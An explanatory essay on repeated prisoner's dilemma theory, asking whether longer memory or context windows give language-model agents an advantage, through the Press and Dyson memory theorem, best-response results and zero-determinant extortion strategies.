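# Does longer memory or context give AI agents leverage over one another in repeated interaction?

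## The question, and what memory and leverage mean

In a repeated game, the same players play one game, the *stage game*, many times and see each other's past moves. Two competing firms that set prices every week are playing a repeated game, as are two software agents that negotiate the same kind of contract a thousand times. One player may act on the last round alone while the other has the full record, or one may keep notes from earlier matches while the other starts afresh. The question is whether the player with the better memory gains anything from it, such as a larger share or some control over what the other does. This now matters in practice for agents that run on language models (AI systems that write text and act through software tools), because developers choose how much of the past each agent sees, and their choices differ.

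In some games, the player with the better memory does better, as one would expect. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, give the example of bridge, where a player who remembers all the cards played has the advantage over one who remembers only the last trick. They deny that this carries over to a game that the players repeat indefinitely with the same allowed moves and the same payoffs. In bridge, each card can be played only once, so earlier tricks help a player work out what the hidden hands still hold. In the repeated game, round 900 has the same moves and payoffs as round 1, so earlier rounds can only reveal how the opponent is going to behave. If the opponent acts on the last round alone, it is hard to see how remembering the 898 rounds before it would help.

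### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the theory uses one stage game, the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other has chosen. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

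When a game is repeated, a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. A *strategy* is a rule that specifies what the player does, or with what probability, after every possible history. Its *recall* is the number of past rounds that the rule can use, and a *memory-n* strategy uses the last n. Apart from its opening move, a memory-one strategy is fully described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round: both players cooperated, only the opponent defected, only the player itself defected, or both defected.

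The best-known memory-one strategy is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Its four probabilities are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that made Robert Axelrod's work on the game famous in the early 1980s. The second tournament had 63 entrants, who had all received the results of the first.

If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Theorists avoid this by assuming the game has no last round and measuring the *long-run payoff*, the average per round as the number of rounds grows without limit. A *best response* to a given strategy is one that earns the highest possible long-run payoff against it. Against tit-for-tat, defecting forever earns 1, because the 5 earned in the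 first round has no effect on the long-run average. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, which averages 2.5. Cooperating forever earns 3, and no strategy does better. This best response requires no memory of earlier rounds.

### Leverage

The claim that memory gives a player leverage can mean three things. The player may earn more than its opponent in the same match (a *relative advantage*). It may earn more than it would have earned with less memory against the same opponent (an *absolute advantage*). Or it may be able to fix or steer what the other player earns or does (*control*). Even a player that remembers only one round can have one of these without another. All figures below are long-run payoffs.

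| Opponent's rule | Player's rule | Player earns | Opponent earns | Most the player could earn with no recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Take turns | Take turns as well | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.68 |
| Always defect | Set the opponent's payoff at 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |

Against the unconditional cooperator the player has the largest relative advantage that the game allows, and memory has nothing to do with it.

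The turn-taking opponent cooperates only in the round after it has defected against a cooperating partner, and defects otherwise. A player who remembers the last round can alternate with it, cooperating in one round and defecting in the next, so that both average 2.5 a round. A player with no memory can only cooperate at a constant rate, and earns at most 1.68 a round, by cooperating about 58 percent of the time. Remembering the last round therefore raises the player's payoff by about 0.8 a round, but doesn't lift it above the opponent's.

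For the last row, Press and Dyson found that a player can choose its four probabilities to fix the opponent's long-run payoff at any value from 1 to 3, whatever the opponent does. Cooperating with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, fixes it at 2, whether the opponent always cooperates or always defects. The player's own payoff is 3.67 against the cooperator and 0.75 against the defector. Press and Dyson also show that a player cannot fix its own payoff in this way. So a player can have complete control over the opponent's score while earning less than the opponent, and less than it would have earned by simply defecting.

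Tit-for-tat also gives a player control without an advantage over its opponent. It makes the two players' long-run payoffs equal, and even in a short match, a tit-for-tat player never scores more than its opponent. It won tournaments through high total scores across many matches.

The player with longer recall can even lose. Tit-for-two-tats cooperates unless the opponent has defected twice in a row, so it needs two rounds of recall. Suppose its opponent alternates between defecting and cooperating, which takes at most one round of recall. Tit-for-two-tats never sees two defections in a row, so it never retaliates. The alternating player earns an average of 4 per round and tit-for-two-tats earns 1.5. Against the same opponent, tit-for-tat would have earned 2.5 and constant defection 3. Tit-for-two-tats does badly because of the choice of strategy, not the extra recall, since a player who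 can recall two rounds is free to use only one, or none. A fair test of absolute advantage therefore compares the *best* a player can do with more memory to the best it can do with less, not just two strategies that use different amounts of recall.

### Memory

"More memory" is as imprecise a term as "leverage". A player about to meet tit-for-two-tats might be able to look further back in the current match, or it might have records of earlier matches in which this opponent did not punish single defections. It might know the opponent's rule, perhaps from reading its code. Or it might reason more deeply about the opponent, asking whether the other side will notice it alternating between cooperation and defection and change its rule, and what the other side expects *it* to do about that. A player's *modelling depth* is the number of levels of "she thinks that I think" that it works through.

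These assets can partly substitute for one another. Records of earlier matches are one way to learn an opponent's rule, and a player who knows the rule may then need to remember very little. For example, a player who knows that it faces tit-for-two-tats earns 4 a round by remembering only its own last move. But a result about one asset does not transfer to the others, and in a language-model agent they are in different parts of the system.

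**Rounds of the current match** are kept in the context window, the text a model can draw on while writing a response, including the response itself. Developers measure the window in tokens, chunks of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. In late 2026, a window of about a million tokens is standard for leading models. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists that size for Claude Fable 5.2 and most of the company's other recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which 922,000 can be input. According to Google's *Long context*, many Gemini models have a window of a million tokens or more. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens hold about 2,500 pages. If recording one round of the prisoner's dilemma takes twenty tokens, a million tokens hold 50,000 rounds.

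So the size of the window hardly constrains recall in simple games any more, though how well the model uses what is in the window may still do so. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens", but it also warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. A long negotiation in prose can also outgrow the window. The developer can then turn on what Anthropic calls compaction, which replaces the earlier rounds with a summary. Anthropic's newer models keep their earlier reasoning in the window by default, including any view they have formed of an opponent. Many older models drop that reasoning between turns, which leaves the agent with its past moves but not its reasons for them.

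The context window can also vary between products that use the same model. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6 with 500,000 tokens in ordinary chat, 200,000 in its Cowork product and up to a million in its programming tool, Claude Code. Two copies of the same model can therefore interact with unequal recall. Experimenters create the same inequality deliberately by varying the *history length*, the number of past rounds shown in an agent's prompt. An agent's *within-episode memory* is what it keeps, by any means, about earlier rounds of the current match.

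**Records across matches**, or *cross-episode memory*, must be stored outside the context window. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool with which a model writes notes to files that persist between sessions, checks them before starting a task, and can revise or delete them. Whoever runs the agent keeps the files on their own systems, and so decides what the agent may carry from one encounter to the next. In the Claude apps, the model can also search a user's past conversations and pull the relevant passages into the window, which Anthropic and others call retrieval.

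According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts, gained a background process that draws on past chats in April 2025, and in 2026 received a new system that builds on that process and updates what it holds as time passes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that there is no separate storage limit on the chat history the model can refer to, but that the system does not retain every detail. These consumer features are built to serve a user, not to outplay a counterpart, but the machinery for keeping records on someone is the same in both cases. The records need not come from the agent's own dealings with that person. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* says that memory this assistant forms in a workspace's public channels is available across the whole workspace.

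**Knowledge of the opponent's rule** can come from a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and don't change in ordinary use. Tit-for-tat is common in the published literature, so a model trained on that literature can plausibly recognise it within a few rounds, through training rather than recall. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026, so anything the model knows about an opponent that appeared later has to come from its context window or stored notes.

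**Modelling depth** corresponds loosely to how much a model reasons when it is used. OpenAI lets developers set this effort for GPT-6 Astra at five levels, from low to max. More effort allows more levels of "she thinks that I think" but doesn't guarantee them, since a model may use the extra tokens for arithmetic. Press and Dyson make the most basic distinction of this kind, between two players who could have exactly the same recall. Their "evolutionary" player adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering the other side's strategy. A player with a theory of mind assumes that the opponent has its own strategy and can change it.

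### Where the question has a clean answer

Press and Dyson proved that a player gains nothing from a longer memory against an opponent who sticks to a short-memory strategy. A player can act on this result only if the opponent's strategy is fixed and known, the stage game stays the same, and only long-run payoffs matter. Each of these conditions fails in many real interactions.

An opponent who learns breaks the assumption of a fixed rule, because today's move then affects which rule the opponent will follow next month. A fixed rule that the player does not know causes a different problem. Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats behave identically towards anyone who always cooperates, but the best responses to them differ. Steady cooperation earns 3 points a round against either rule, while alternating between cooperation and defection earns 2.5 against tit-for-tat and 4 against tit-for-two-tats.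 To find out which rule it faces, a player has to defect once, watch how the opponent responds, and remember the result.

In bridge, the stage game changes from round to round. The same is true of many real dealings, because budgets run down and bargainers' offers reveal what they were hiding.

In a match of exactly ten rounds against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 30 points. Cooperating nine times and defecting in the tenth round earns 32, because tit-for-tat has no eleventh round in which to retaliate. To do this, the player has to know that the tenth round has come, which takes either a clock or a memory of the nine rounds before it. The two extra points raise the player's total by almost 7 percent over ten rounds, but over a million rounds they add practically nothing to the long-run payoff per round.

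## Why extra memory gains nothing against a fixed short-memory strategy

Press and Dyson prove their theorem about memory in a short appendix. Suppose the opponent follows a fixed rule that uses only the last *n* rounds, while the player follows any rule at all, even one that uses the last thousand. Press and Dyson show that some other rule for the player, which also uses only the last *n* rounds, would give the opponent exactly the same long-run payoff. Their proof also shows that every combination of moves would occur just as often under the shorter rule, so the player's own long-run payoff would be the same too.

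### A player who counts

Suppose the player repeats the sequence cooperate, cooperate, cooperate, defect (C, C, C, D) against tit-for-tat. Once the pattern has settled, every cycle of four rounds looks like this:

| Round of the cycle | Player | Tit-for-tat | Player earns | Tit-for-tat earns | Player's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | 0 | 5 | C |
| 2 | C | C | 3 | 3 | C |
| 3 | C | C | 3 | 3 | D |
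| 4 | D | C | 5 | 0 | C |

Each side earns 11 points per cycle, or 2.75 a round. Rounds 2 and 3 both end in mutual cooperation, but the player has to cooperate after round 2 and defect after round 3. If it remembered only the last round, it could not tell these two situations apart, so it has to count rounds, for example by remembering its own last three moves.

A player with one round of recall can replace the count with a coin. The counting player defects after half of the rounds of mutual cooperation, so the forgetful player tosses a coin after each of them and defects on heads. After every other outcome that occurs in this match, the counting player cooperates, and so does the forgetful one. (Mutual defection never occurs, so the response to it makes no difference.)

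In 400 rounds, the counting player's match contains 200 rounds of mutual cooperation, 100 in which only the player defects, and 100 in which only tit-for-tat defects. If the player uses the coin instead, starting from those totals, the 200 rounds of mutual cooperation lead, on average, to 100 more such rounds and 100 defections by the player. Tit-for-tat answers each defection by defecting in the next round, while the player cooperates, and mutual cooperation then resumes. The totals are again 200, 100 and 100, and both sides still earn 2.75 a round.

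In one match, the counting player defects exactly every fourth round. In the other, where a coin decides, the next defection comes three rounds later half of the time and occasionally six or seven rounds later, with an average of four. Tit-for-tat can't tell these patterns apart because it looks back over only one round, though a player that looked back over twenty probably could.

### The proof

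At any point in the match, the player uses a history with two parts. Both players can use the last *n* rounds, called *s* for shared. Only the player uses the older rounds, called *e* for extra. The opponent's next move is *x*, and the player's is *y*.

The two players choose at the same time, and the opponent's rule ignores *e*. For any given history, the chance of the pair (*x*, *y*) is therefore the product of two separate chances, P(*x* | *s*) and P(*y* | *s*, *e*), where the upright bar means "given". Statisticians call this conditional independence. Averaging over all histories, in proportion to how often each one occurs, gives the overall frequency of each pair of moves:

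P(*x*, *y*) = Σₛ Σₑ P(*x* | *s*) · P(*y* | *s*, *e*) · P(*s*, *e*)

The frequency of a full history, P(*s*, *e*), equals P(*s*) · P(*e* | *s*). Since *e* does not appear in the opponent's term, that term can move outside the sum over *e*:

P(*x*, *y*) = Σₛ P(*s*) · P(*x* | *s*) · [ Σₑ P(*y* | *s*, *e*) · P(*e* | *s*) ]

The bracket is the player's chance of choosing *y*, averaged over the older histories that can precede *s*. It depends only on *s*, so it is a rule with *n* rounds of recall. In the example, when *s* is mutual cooperation in the last round, half the time the players also both cooperated in the round before, and the counting player now defects. The other half of the time they did not, and the counting player cooperates. Its chance of cooperating is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, which averages to the coin toss.

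The argument is still incomplete, because the frequencies P(*s*) come from the match that the long rule produced, and the short rule might have led to different ones. Press and Dyson fill this gap with an argument from a second appendix, which they wrote for a player who changes strategy as often as every round. They count how often each outcome occurs and what follows it. The observed frequencies stay the same when the player switches to its own averages, as the 200, 100 and 100 did.

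The opening moves can still matter. Two tit-for-tat players each average 3 points a round if both open with cooperation, 2.5 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) point out in the preprint of *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that the first *n* rounds determine the long-run pattern of play in such cases. So the averaged rule sometimes needs the right opening as well.

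The player also may not know the short rule, even though it exists. Press and Dyson note that to calculate the averages, the player has to play or simulate the long rule for long enough to see which histories occur. Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, a bachelor's thesis on their paper, similarly notes that we can say after a match that a shorter rule would have produced the same play, but the players did not necessarily know this while they were playing.

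### The best response needs no more memory than the opponent has

The theorem implies that a player looking for a best response to a memory-*n* strategy need only consider memory-*n* strategies. Levínský, Neyman and Zelený (2020) prove in *Should I Remember More Than You?* that a best response exists among these strategies and that it does not require randomising.

Their proof takes a different route from Press and Dyson's. Once the opponent's rule is fixed, only the player has decisions to make. The *state* of this one-person problem is what the opponent currently remembers. In each state, each of the player's moves has an expected immediate payoff and a probability of leading to each next state, and neither depends on how the state came about. This makes the problem a Markov decision process, and results from the 1960s by David Blackwell and Cyrus Derman guarantee that it has an optimal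 plan with one definite move for each state. The player therefore needs to track only what the opponent remembers.

Levínský and colleagues also cover players who care more about early rounds than late ones. Economists model this with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a point earned next round. Against tit-for-tat, the best response depends on this number:

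- Above 2/3, the player should always cooperate.
- Between 1/4 and 2/3, it should alternate, starting with defection.
- Below 1/4, it should always defect.

An impatient player thus behaves very differently from a patient one, but it doesn't need a longer memory. Of the three plans, the one that requires the most memory uses only the player's own last move.

The result also covers some opponents whose behavior depends on more than a fixed number of recent rounds. *Grim trigger*, for example, cooperates until the other side first defects and then defects forever. That defection may lie thousands of rounds back, so no fixed window is long enough. Yet grim trigger only has to track whether the other side has ever defected, which a machine with two internal states can do. Levínský and colleagues show that for any machine with *k* states, another *k*-state machine can play a best response. They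 extend their result to games with more than two players by treating all the other players, whose rules are fixed, as a single opponent.

A longer memory also gives no advantage to a player who wants to lower the opponent's payoff rather than maximise their own. *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, against an opponent with limited recall, any rule, however complex, has a counterpart that uses only what the opponent remembers and gives *both* players the same payoffs as the original rule. This extends Press and Dyson's equivalence to discounted payoffs.

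Both results require the opponent's memory to be *recursive*, meaning that what it remembers after a round depends only on what it remembered before the round and on the round itself. Recall of the last *n* rounds is recursive, because the opponent drops the oldest round and adds the newest. A memory that holds only the round before last is not recursive, because updating it would require a round that the opponent didn't remember.

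Levínský and colleagues construct a game to show that, without this condition, a better memory can help even when the opponent's rule is fixed and the player knows it. The player earns a point whenever the opponent picks action 2. The opponent picks 2 in round 2 if the player chose 1 in round 1, and picks 2 in round 4 if the player chose 2 in round 3. Otherwise it picks 1. A player who can tell round 1 from round 3 collects both points. But the opponent's memory puts the start of round 1 and the start of round 3 in the same category, so a player restricted to the opponent's categories must behave the same way in both rounds and can expect only one point before discounting.

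Some language-model agents may have memories that are not recursive. An agent that works from a running summary has a recursive memory if it writes each new summary from the old one and the latest round. An agent that retrieves passages from its files may not, because a passage can return to its context many rounds after leaving it. A rival that tracked only the agent's context could then do worse than one that also tracked its files. LaPorte and colleagues show that any such memory can be made recursive by distinguishing more finely between histories, which here would mean tracking the files as well.

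### Testing the premises

The theorem requires the opponent's rule to be fixed, but it still applies if the player changes its own strategy every round. The proof relies on this premise to write the opponent's term as P(*x* | *s*), without *e*. If the opponent learns from the match, older rounds have shaped how it now responds, so the term must include *e*. The term must also include *e* if the rule is fixed but the player does not know it. For example, if the opponent could be either tit-for-tat or tit-for-two-tats, its response to a defection fifty rounds ago helps to predict its next move, and averaging over the older history loses that information.

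The premise of an **unchanging stage game** is stronger than necessary. The theorem of Levínský and colleagues allows the payoffs to change from round to round on a known schedule, as long as both players can use the round number. It also allows *stochastic games*, in which the current situation, such as how much stock two competing firms hold, depends on earlier moves. If everyone can see the current stock, a firm gains nothing from remembering how it ran down. Change alone doesn't make memory valuable, but hidden information does, as in bridge, where the other hands are hidden.

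Even a private record gives a player no advantage against an opponent whose rule responds only to public signals. Levínský and colleagues consider this case, where the player's record might include its own past actions, which the opponent never observed.

The result still holds when future payoffs are discounted, but the opening moves matter more. Without discounting, the first move usually has no effect on the long-run average payoff. With discounting, it always matters, as *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) shows for memory-one strategies. The short-memory rule must therefore also specify its first moves.

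Matches with a known end are a more serious but limited exception. Defecting in the last round against tit-for-tat gains 2 extra points, which average 0.2 a round over ten rounds but only 0.01 over two hundred. Levínský and colleagues prove the general result that for any margin, however small, the best short-memory rule comes within that margin of every other rule once the match is long enough. In a negotiation of ten exchanges, the effect is too large to ignore. Even there, the player needs the round number, not the record of past moves. A ten-round match is a game whose payoffs drop to zero after round ten, so the result on changing payoffs applies.

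Finally, a player's long-run average payoff may not exist. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe mention a player who cooperates for one round, defects for two, cooperates for four, and so on, doubling each time. Against tit-for-tat, this player's average swings between about 1.67 and 2.33 forever. Levínský and colleagues handle such cases by comparing the lowest level to which the best response's average keeps returning with the highest level to which any other rule's average keeps returning. The best response still does at least as well. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns an average of 3, above the 2.33 peak.

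### Opponents who watch only the other side

A *reactive-n* strategy uses only the other side's last *n* moves. Tit-for-tat uses the last move, and tit-for-two-tats uses the last two. In the published version of *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) prove that a player facing a reactive-*n* strategy has a best response that uses only the player's own last *n* moves, because those are the only moves the opponent takes into account.

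This makes best responses much easier to find. With two rounds of recall there are 65,536 strategies that don't randomise, but only 16 depend on the player's own moves alone. Glynatsi and colleagues used this smaller set to work out which reactive strategies can keep cooperation stable. They studied the *donation game*, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*. A *partner* strategy is never the first to defect, and no opponent can earn more against it than by always cooperating.

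Suppose a player responds only to how many times the other side defected in the last *n* rounds. It is a partner if it always cooperates when that number is zero, and cooperates with a probability of at most 1 − *kc*/(*nb*) after *k* defections. With a benefit *b* of 3, a cost *c* of 1 and a memory *n* of two rounds, that limit is 5/6 after one defection and 2/3 after two. If the player cooperates at exactly those limits, no opponent can earn more than 2 a round, even one that remembers the whole match. Always defecting earns 3 × 2/3 = 2, alternating earns 3 × 5/6 − 1/2 = 2, and always cooperating earns 3 − 1 = 2.

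This protection is only against an absolute advantage. The constant defector earns 2 a round, while its partner loses 0.67 because it cooperates two-thirds of the time and gets nothing back. The defector has a large relative advantage but has gained nothing by defecting.

LaPorte and colleagues use a slightly more generous strategy in the same game to show when a player benefits from going outside a given class of strategies. Their strategy also has a two-round memory. It cooperates with probability 0.85 after one remembered defection, just above the 5/6 limit, and never cooperates after two. It earns 2 a round against itself, and no other reactive-2 strategy earns more against it. But a player who alternates between cooperation and defection earns 2.05 a round against it.

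The alternating player exploits the generous strategy while remembering only its own last move. The reactive strategies cannot copy it, even with two moves of memory, because they remember the opponent's last two moves and not their own. A researcher who simulated only reactive strategies would therefore conclude that the generous one was stable, even though a simpler rule of a different kind can exploit it. LaPorte and colleagues call a class of strategies *complete* when this mistake cannot happen. The memory-*n* strategies, which use both players' moves, form a complete class.

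Sometimes the player can remember even less than its opponent. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025) prove in *Can I afford to remember less than you?* that the player's own last *n* − 1 moves are enough for a best response to a reactive-*n* strategy, provided the game is *additive*. In an additive game, each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on its own move and another that depends on the other player's. The donation game is additive because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not additive, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

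A forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which lets half of all defections go unpunished, shows the difference. These are the player's long-run payoffs against it:

| Game | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (benefit 3, cost 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Standard prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |

In the donation game, alternating earns exactly the average of what the two constant strategies earn, so it can never beat the better of them, and the player can do its best without memory. In the standard game, alternating beats both constant strategies. A player without memory can earn at most 3.125 points a round there, by cooperating at random half of the time, so remembering its own last move gains it at least an eighth of a point a round.

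Lesigang and colleagues' general proof works the same way. A deterministic rule that uses only the player's own past moves eventually repeats a loop of moves. Suppose that at two points in the loop the last *n* − 1 moves are identical but the next moves differ. The player can then cut the loop at those points and join the ends to make two shorter loops. Additivity makes the long loop's payoff a weighted average of the short loops' payoffs, so at least one short loop has a payoff no lower than the long loop's. The player keeps that one and repeats the procedure until the last *n* − 1 moves are enough to determine the next move. The result fails in games that are not additive, and against opponents who also take their own past moves into account.

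### Does the shorter memory win?

Press and Dyson conclude that whoever remembers least "in effect sets the rules of the game". The Max Planck Society's *Players Can Succeed with Less Memory in Game Settings* (2025), a summary of the work by Lesigang and colleagues, makes a slightly stronger claim, that "the player with less memory can determine the optimal complexity of the game". The theorem compares what a player earns with a long memory to what the same player could earn with a short one. It does not compare the player with its opponent, so it does not show that forgetfulness is an asset, even though these quotations are easily read that way. For example, an opponent who always cooperates has the shortest memory possible, and it earns 0 a round against constant defection while the player earns 5.

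The opponent's rule determines the set of possible results. McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games*, describe this set for opponents with memory-one strategies that never cooperate or defect with certainty. If we plot the player's long-run payoff against the opponent's for every rule the player could use, however long its memory, the points fill a polygon with at most 11 corners. McAvoy and Nowak find these corners by trying 11 simple memory-one replies. The player chooses a point in the polygon by choosing its own rule, but a longer memory doesn't make the polygon larger.

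The opponent can choose a polygon that suits it very well, and can even flatten the polygon into a line, which is how extortionate strategies secure an unequal split. But this power comes from the fixed rule, not the short memory, since a player with perfect recall can also commit to a memory-one rule and leave the other side to respond.

An opponent who plays a fixed rule may do better with a longer memory. McAvoy and Nowak study gradual rules, in which the opponent keeps a running probability of cooperating and shifts it a little after each of the player's moves. This probability therefore reflects the whole match, with older moves counting less. They pair every memory-one strategy with a gradual one, and prove that the payoffs possible against the gradual strategy all lie within the polygon of payoffs for its memory-one partner. An opponent who wants to limit what the player can achieve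 should therefore prefer the gradual rule.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies*, accept that a memory-one player can treat any long-memory opponent as a memory-one opponent. But they add that a long-memory strategy's payoff against a copy of itself may depend on how much it remembers. Press and Dyson's theorem does not reduce that match to a memory-one game, because neither player has a short memory.

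## Extortion with one round of memory

A player who commits to the right memory-one rule can force a fixed relation between the two long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does and however much it remembers. Press and Dyson call such rules *zero-determinant strategies*. Some fix the opponent's payoff, like the rule that held it at 2. Under others, which Press and Dyson call *extortionate*, the opponent can earn more only if the player gains several times as much.

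### One column of a determinant

The player cooperates with probability p₁ if both cooperated in the last round, p₂ if only the player did, p₃ if only the opponent did, and p₄ if both defected. The opponent's probabilities, q₁ to q₄, are defined the same way from its own side, so q₂ applies when only the opponent cooperated.

The match then moves between four outcomes, and the probability of each next outcome depends only on the present one, so the match is a Markov chain. After mutual cooperation, for example, the probability of mutual cooperation again is p₁q₁, and the probability that only the player cooperates is p₁(1 − q₁). The sixteen such probabilities form a 4 × 4 matrix M. In a long match the four outcomes settle into frequencies v = (v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄) that another round leaves unchanged, so vM = v. Equivalently, v(M − I) = 0, where I is the identity matrix.

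Cramer's rule, a standard result about linear equations, expresses these frequencies through determinants built from three columns of M − I. (A determinant is a single number calculated from a square matrix, and it is zero whenever two columns are identical.) If we replace the fourth column with any four numbers f₁ to f₄, the determinant is proportional to v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + v₃f₃ + v₄f₄. Adding one column to another doesn't change a determinant, so Press and Dyson add the first column to the second and the third. The matrix becomes:

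| Last round (player, opponent) | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| C, D | p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| D, C | p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| D, D | p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

Column 2 contains only the player's own probabilities. If column 4 lists the player's payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1), the determinant equals the player's long-run payoff *s*ₓ times a constant. If it lists the opponent's payoffs (3, 5, 0, 1), the determinant equals the opponent's long-run payoff *s*ᵧ times the same constant. If it is all ones, the determinant equals the constant itself.

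Now suppose the player picks three numbers α, β and γ, and sets its probabilities so that column 2 equals α times its own payoffs, plus β times the opponent's payoffs, plus γ. If column 4 holds the same combination, two columns are identical and the determinant is zero. Therefore

α*s*ₓ + β*s*ᵧ + γ = 0

and no choice of q₁ to q₄ can change that.

We can also reach this result without a matrix. Column 2 lists the expected change in the player's probability of cooperating from one round to the next, such as p₁ − 1 after mutual cooperation and p₄ after mutual defection. Over T rounds, these changes add up to the difference between the player's probabilities of cooperating at the end and at the start. That difference is at most 1, so the average change per round is at most 1/T, which is close to zero in a long match. This argument doesn't depend on the opponent's rule, so the result holds however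 much the opponent remembers. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, credits this extension beyond memory-one opponents to Akin, and also covers matches in which the average payoffs never converge.

### Fixing a payoff and taking a share

When α is zero, the relation involves only the opponent's payoff. For example, the rule with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has −0.2, −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in column 2. Each entry equals 0.4 minus 0.2 times the opponent's payoff in that outcome, so 0.4 − 0.2*s*ᵧ = 0 and the opponent earns 2.

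An opponent in this position has no reason to prefer one move to another. Press and Dyson suggest that the player could supply a reason by slowly switching between payoff levels, for example to reward some arbitrary property of the opponent's last 1,000 moves. A long record would help the player here because it needs to see those moves to choose a level, although it only needs to remember one round to hold that level. If both players know about these strategies, each can set the other's payoff at 3, and then neither gains by defecting.

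Extortion ties the two payoffs together. Call whatever a player earns above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 its *surplus*. An extortionate strategy makes the player's surplus a fixed multiple χ of the opponent's, and this multiple is the *extortion factor*. Press and Dyson's example has a factor of 3 and the probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0:

| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Extortioner cooperates next with chance | Change in its cooperation | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × opponent's |
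|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| C, D | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| D, C | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is 26 times the third. Since the changes in cooperation average to zero, the last column does too, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the opponent's.

The opponent can still choose how large both surpluses are:

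| Opponent's reply | Extortioner earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate at random half of the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |

When the extortioner plays the constant cooperator, both cooperate in an average of 7 rounds out of 11, and the extortioner alone defects in the other 4. The cooperator therefore earns an average of 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, per round.

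However long the opponent's memory, no strategy earns it more than cooperating in every round. Both payoffs must rise together along a line that starts at 1 each. The line ends at the edge of the possible payoffs, where in each round either both players cooperate or only the extortioner defects, so the opponent always cooperates.

### What recall is worth to the player who commits

Suppose the player has to announce its rule, and the opponent then picks a best response. With no recall, the player can only cooperate at a constant rate. Defecting raises the opponent's payoff in every round without lowering its later payoffs, so the opponent always defects. The player then gets 1 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so it can earn at most 1 per round.

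An agent can extort another with only one round of memory. Against an opponent that always cooperates, an extortioner with factor χ earns (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the opponent earns (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). At χ = 10, the payoffs are 4.13 and 1.31. As χ grows, the extortioner's payoff approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, and the opponent's falls towards 1.

The player can't average more than 13/3 points a round, however much it remembers. The opponent can secure at least 1 point a round by always defecting, so its best response never earns less than that. The player does best while leaving the opponent an average of 1 if it cooperates with the opponent in a third of the rounds and exploits it in the rest, which earns the player (3 + 5 + 5)/3 = 13/3. The first round of recall adds up to 3.33 points a round, and a second therefore brings no worthwhile further gain.

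This large gain is consistent with the theorem that extra memory gains nothing against a fixed short-memory strategy, because here the opponent chooses its strategy in response to the player's. The player needs memory to make its behaviour depend on how the opponent treats it.

Approaching the limit also weakens the opponent's incentive to cooperate. At a factor of 100, full cooperation earns the opponent only 0.03 more per round than constant defection. An opponent that calculates exactly would still cooperate, but one that learns from experience could easily miss so small a difference.

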